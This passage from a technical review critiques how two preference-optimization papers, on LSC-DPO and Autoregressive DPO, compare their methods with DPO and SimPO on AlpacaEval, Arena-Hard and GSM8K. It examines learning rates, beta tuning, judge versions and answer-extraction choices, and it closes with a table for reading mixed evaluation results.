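Qu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000005 for every method in their main comparison. They follow the training recipe of Meng and colleagues, who searched four learning rates for each method because the best one varied. Meng and colleagues' results for the same kind of Llama model look different.

| Method | AlpacaEval, Meng and colleagues (%) | AlpacaEval, Qu and colleagues (%) |
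|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 19.2 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 16.9 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| ORPO | 12.2 | 6.4 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 19.7 |

SimPO led DPO by 3.8 points in 2024 and leads it by half a point here. Some rivals did better this time and others much worse, so nothing suggests that Qu and colleagues deliberately weakened them. But SimPO's earlier score is within a point of LSC-DPO's 22.7%, so this comparison can't show whether LSC-DPO is better than a well-tuned SimPO.

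DPO might also have scored higher with a lower $\beta$. Qu and colleagues tested five values and got the best result, 19.2%, from the lowest, 0.01, so the obvious next step is to test smaller ones. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that 0.005 worked best for DPO on Mistral 7B.

LSC-DPO probably ended training with a lower $\beta$ than DPO, so part of its gain could come from the smaller $\beta$ rather than from continuous adjustment. At the end of plain DPO training on Llama, $\sigma(-z)$ was about 0.343, so $z$ was about 0.65. Holding $z$ at 0.40 with a similar margin takes a $\beta$ of about 0.006.

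Qu and colleagues partly tested this. They trained Llama with three fixed schedules that moved $\beta$ between the same starting and final values as LSC-DPO. The best schedule scored 20.3%, 2.4 points below LSC-DPO. The experiment is well designed, but the gap is within the margin of ±3.0, and the comparison still lacks plain DPO with $\beta$ held at 0.005.

The paper's best-supported result, which its headline leaves out, is that a developer who doesn't know the right $\beta$ loses much less with LSC-DPO.

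| Initial $\beta$ | DPO (%) | ε-DPO (%) | LSC-DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 22.7 |
| 0.05 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 19.6 |
| 0.10 | 8.7 | 12.9 | 19.1 |
| 0.30 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 15.3 |
| 0.80 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 15.2 |

For the four larger starting values of $\beta$, LSC-DPO leads DPO by 7 to 10 points and ε-DPO by at least 4. All of these gaps exceed the margin, and most would remain even with considerable seed variance. The claim of robustness to a bad initial $\beta$ therefore holds up on Llama, the only model the evidence covers.

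### Judge version and reply length

The paper says that its AlpacaEval runs follow the official settings but doesn't name the judge. This omission matters more than usual here. Qu and colleagues left Arena-Hard out of their main results because OpenAI had retired its judge, the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo. According to Meng and colleagues, that model was also the standard judge for AlpacaEval, so the AlpacaEval runs either took place before OpenAI retired it or used a different judge.

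Qu and colleagues say they ran all methods through the same evaluation pipeline, so comparisons within their table should be fair whichever judge they used. The comparison above with the 2024 scores is less reliable.

The 2026 comparison tested Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge, on the Llama models that Meng and colleagues had released, before dropping the benchmark.

| Model | GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 2024 (%) | GPT-4.1 as judge (%) |
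|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.3 | 26.4 |
| DPO | 15.9 | 16.3 |
| SimPO | 23.4 | 20.1 |

With the old judge, preference optimization greatly raised the model's score. With the new one, all eight preference-trained models scored below the SFT model, in most cases by far more than the noise. The SFT model's score jumped by 23 points, which is so large that someone should read its replies and rule out a fault in the set-up. If the result is real, the AlpacaEval gains may also depend on the judge.

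Qu and colleagues deserve credit for printing these figures. They say they left out Arena-Hard because the new scores can't be compared with published ones. But comparing LSC-DPO with DPO doesn't require published scores, since one judge can score both models today. Without an Arena-Hard result for LSC-DPO, the paper can't show whether the method's lead holds under a newer judge.

They give no reply lengths either, but if LSC-DPO won by writing longer replies than DPO, its lead should shrink once AlpacaEval corrects for length. On Llama, the lead is 3.4 points before the correction and 3.5 after it, and on Qwen it grows from 3.0 to 4.9. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the lead, though headings, lists and tone still might (see section 5).

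### The same recipe, with opposite effects on GSM8K

Qu and colleagues found that DPO raised Llama's GSM8K score by 5.8 points and SimPO raised it by 3.3. Meng and colleagues used almost the same recipe and found that DPO lowered the score by 7.7 points and SimPO lowered it by 14.8 (section 3).

Qu and colleagues also ran the released SimPO models through their own exact-answer tests and report "highly similar results", but give no figures. If they mean similar to their own SimPO scores, a model that scored 31.5% on GSM8K in 2024 scores somewhere near 52.5% in their set-up. Retraining can't explain that difference because the model is the same, which would suggest that the tests differ.

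The first possible cause to check would be how the program extracts the answer, and the paper doesn't report whether it used strict or flexible matching. Publishing the strict and flexible scores for the SFT, DPO and LSC-DPO models would show whether preference optimization improved the models' arithmetic or only the format of their answers. The narrower claim that LSC-DPO didn't lower the score in this test holds either way.

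### A second case: Autoregressive DPO

Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, also report math and chat results for one method, ADPO. Plain DPO adds up the evidence from a whole reply and then applies the logistic function once. ADPO cuts each reply into $m$ segments and applies the function to each pair of segments:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\sigma\big(\beta S_w(i)-\beta S_l(i)\big)\right]$$

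$S_w(i)$ and $S_l(i)$ are the log-ratios for segment $i$ of the preferred and rejected replies. Suppose $\beta=1$ and there are two segments, with differences $S_w(i)-S_l(i)$ of +3 and −1. DPO adds the differences to get +2, which gives a loss of 0.13. ADPO computes a loss for each segment and adds them, which gives $0.05+1.31=1.36$, so training continues to push up the second segment's difference. With a single segment ($m=1$), ADPO is the same as DPO.

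The math models and the chat models did not share training data. For math, Oi and colleagues trained four models on GSM8K's training problems. For chat, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, using PairRM to choose between the model's own replies. The Llama model trained for math started from the base version of Llama 3 8B, not the Instruct version. The paper therefore gives results for ADPO on two separate tasks, but it can't show whether the chat model kept its math ability, because they did not run the math tests on any chat model.

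| Starting model | GSM8K, DPO (%) | GSM8K, ADPO (%) | Gap (pp) | MATH500 gap (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.37 | 68.08 | +3.7 ± 2.6 | +3.0 ± 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.03 | 78.32 | +1.3 ± 2.2 | +1.4 ± 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 86.96 | 88.10 | +1.1 ± 1.8 | +1.6 ± 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 67.78 | 69.98 | +2.2 ± 2.5 | +1.4 ± 4.1 |

Only one of the eight gaps exceeds its approximate margin, but all eight favor ADPO, which would be unlikely if the two methods performed equally well. ADPO probably has a modest advantage over DPO on this kind of math. The size of that advantage is less certain because Oi and colleagues tested nine ways of dividing the replies on these same questions, and their main setting, $m=256$, scored highest for Llama on both tests. The table omits the starting models' scores, so it doesn't show how much either method improved them.

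Unlike Qu and colleagues, Oi and colleagues repeated their training. Their GSM8K scores had standard deviations of at most 0.3 points over three runs, and they conclude that their improvements are larger than the errors. Those standard deviations don't include data noise (section 6), which is most of the uncertainty here.

ADPO's headline score on AlpacaEval is 45.8%, compared with 40.3% for DPO and 44.7% for SimPO. The paper gives $m=256$ as its main setting, but the 45.8% and the accompanying raw win rate match the row for $m=128$. With $m=256$, ADPO scores 44.6%, about the same as SimPO. It is therefore reasonable to claim that ADPO matches SimPO, but whether it does better is unresolved.

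The comparison with DPO has another problem. Oi and colleagues probably took the SFT, DPO and SimPO scores from Meng and colleagues, because the scores match to the last printed digit on all three judged benchmarks. If so, a different judge or training program could account for some of the 5.5-point lead. Training one chat model with $m=1$ in the set-up of Oi and colleagues would settle this.

Their other settings provide some of the missing evidence. The score was 41.0% with $m=2$, which is nearly DPO, and between 44.1% and 45.8% with 16 or more segments. Assuming the same judge scored all of these models, the difference is larger than the noise and suggests that using more segments helps.

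### Reading mixed results

LSC-DPO has a higher judged score than DPO and about the same exact-answer scores, which is the first pattern in the table below. ADPO fits none of the patterns because its judged and exact-answer scores come from different models. The explanations are starting points, and more than one may apply.

| Judged score | Exact-answer score | Likeliest explanations | Next test |
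|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | The replies suit the judge better in style or helpfulness, and ability hasn't changed. The exact-answer test may also be too easy, too hard or too small to register a change. | Rescore the saved replies with style control and a second judge. Check that the exact-answer interval rules out the largest acceptable loss. |
| Up | Down | The answer format changed, the learning rate was too high, or correct solutions became less likely. | Score the saved replies with flexible matching. If the fall remains, retrain at a lower learning rate. |
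| Flat | Up | The training rewarded correct answers, or taught the format that the scoring program expects. The judged prompts may contain little math, or the judge may miss errors. | Compare strict and flexible scores. Then rejudge the math prompts alone, with checked reference answers. |
| Within noise | Within noise | The training did little, its effect is too small for these tests, or gains and losses cancel out. A bug may also have left the model almost unchanged. | Count the questions and prompts whose result changed. If many did, work out the smallest gap the tests can detect, and add prompts or seeds only if a smaller gap would matter. |
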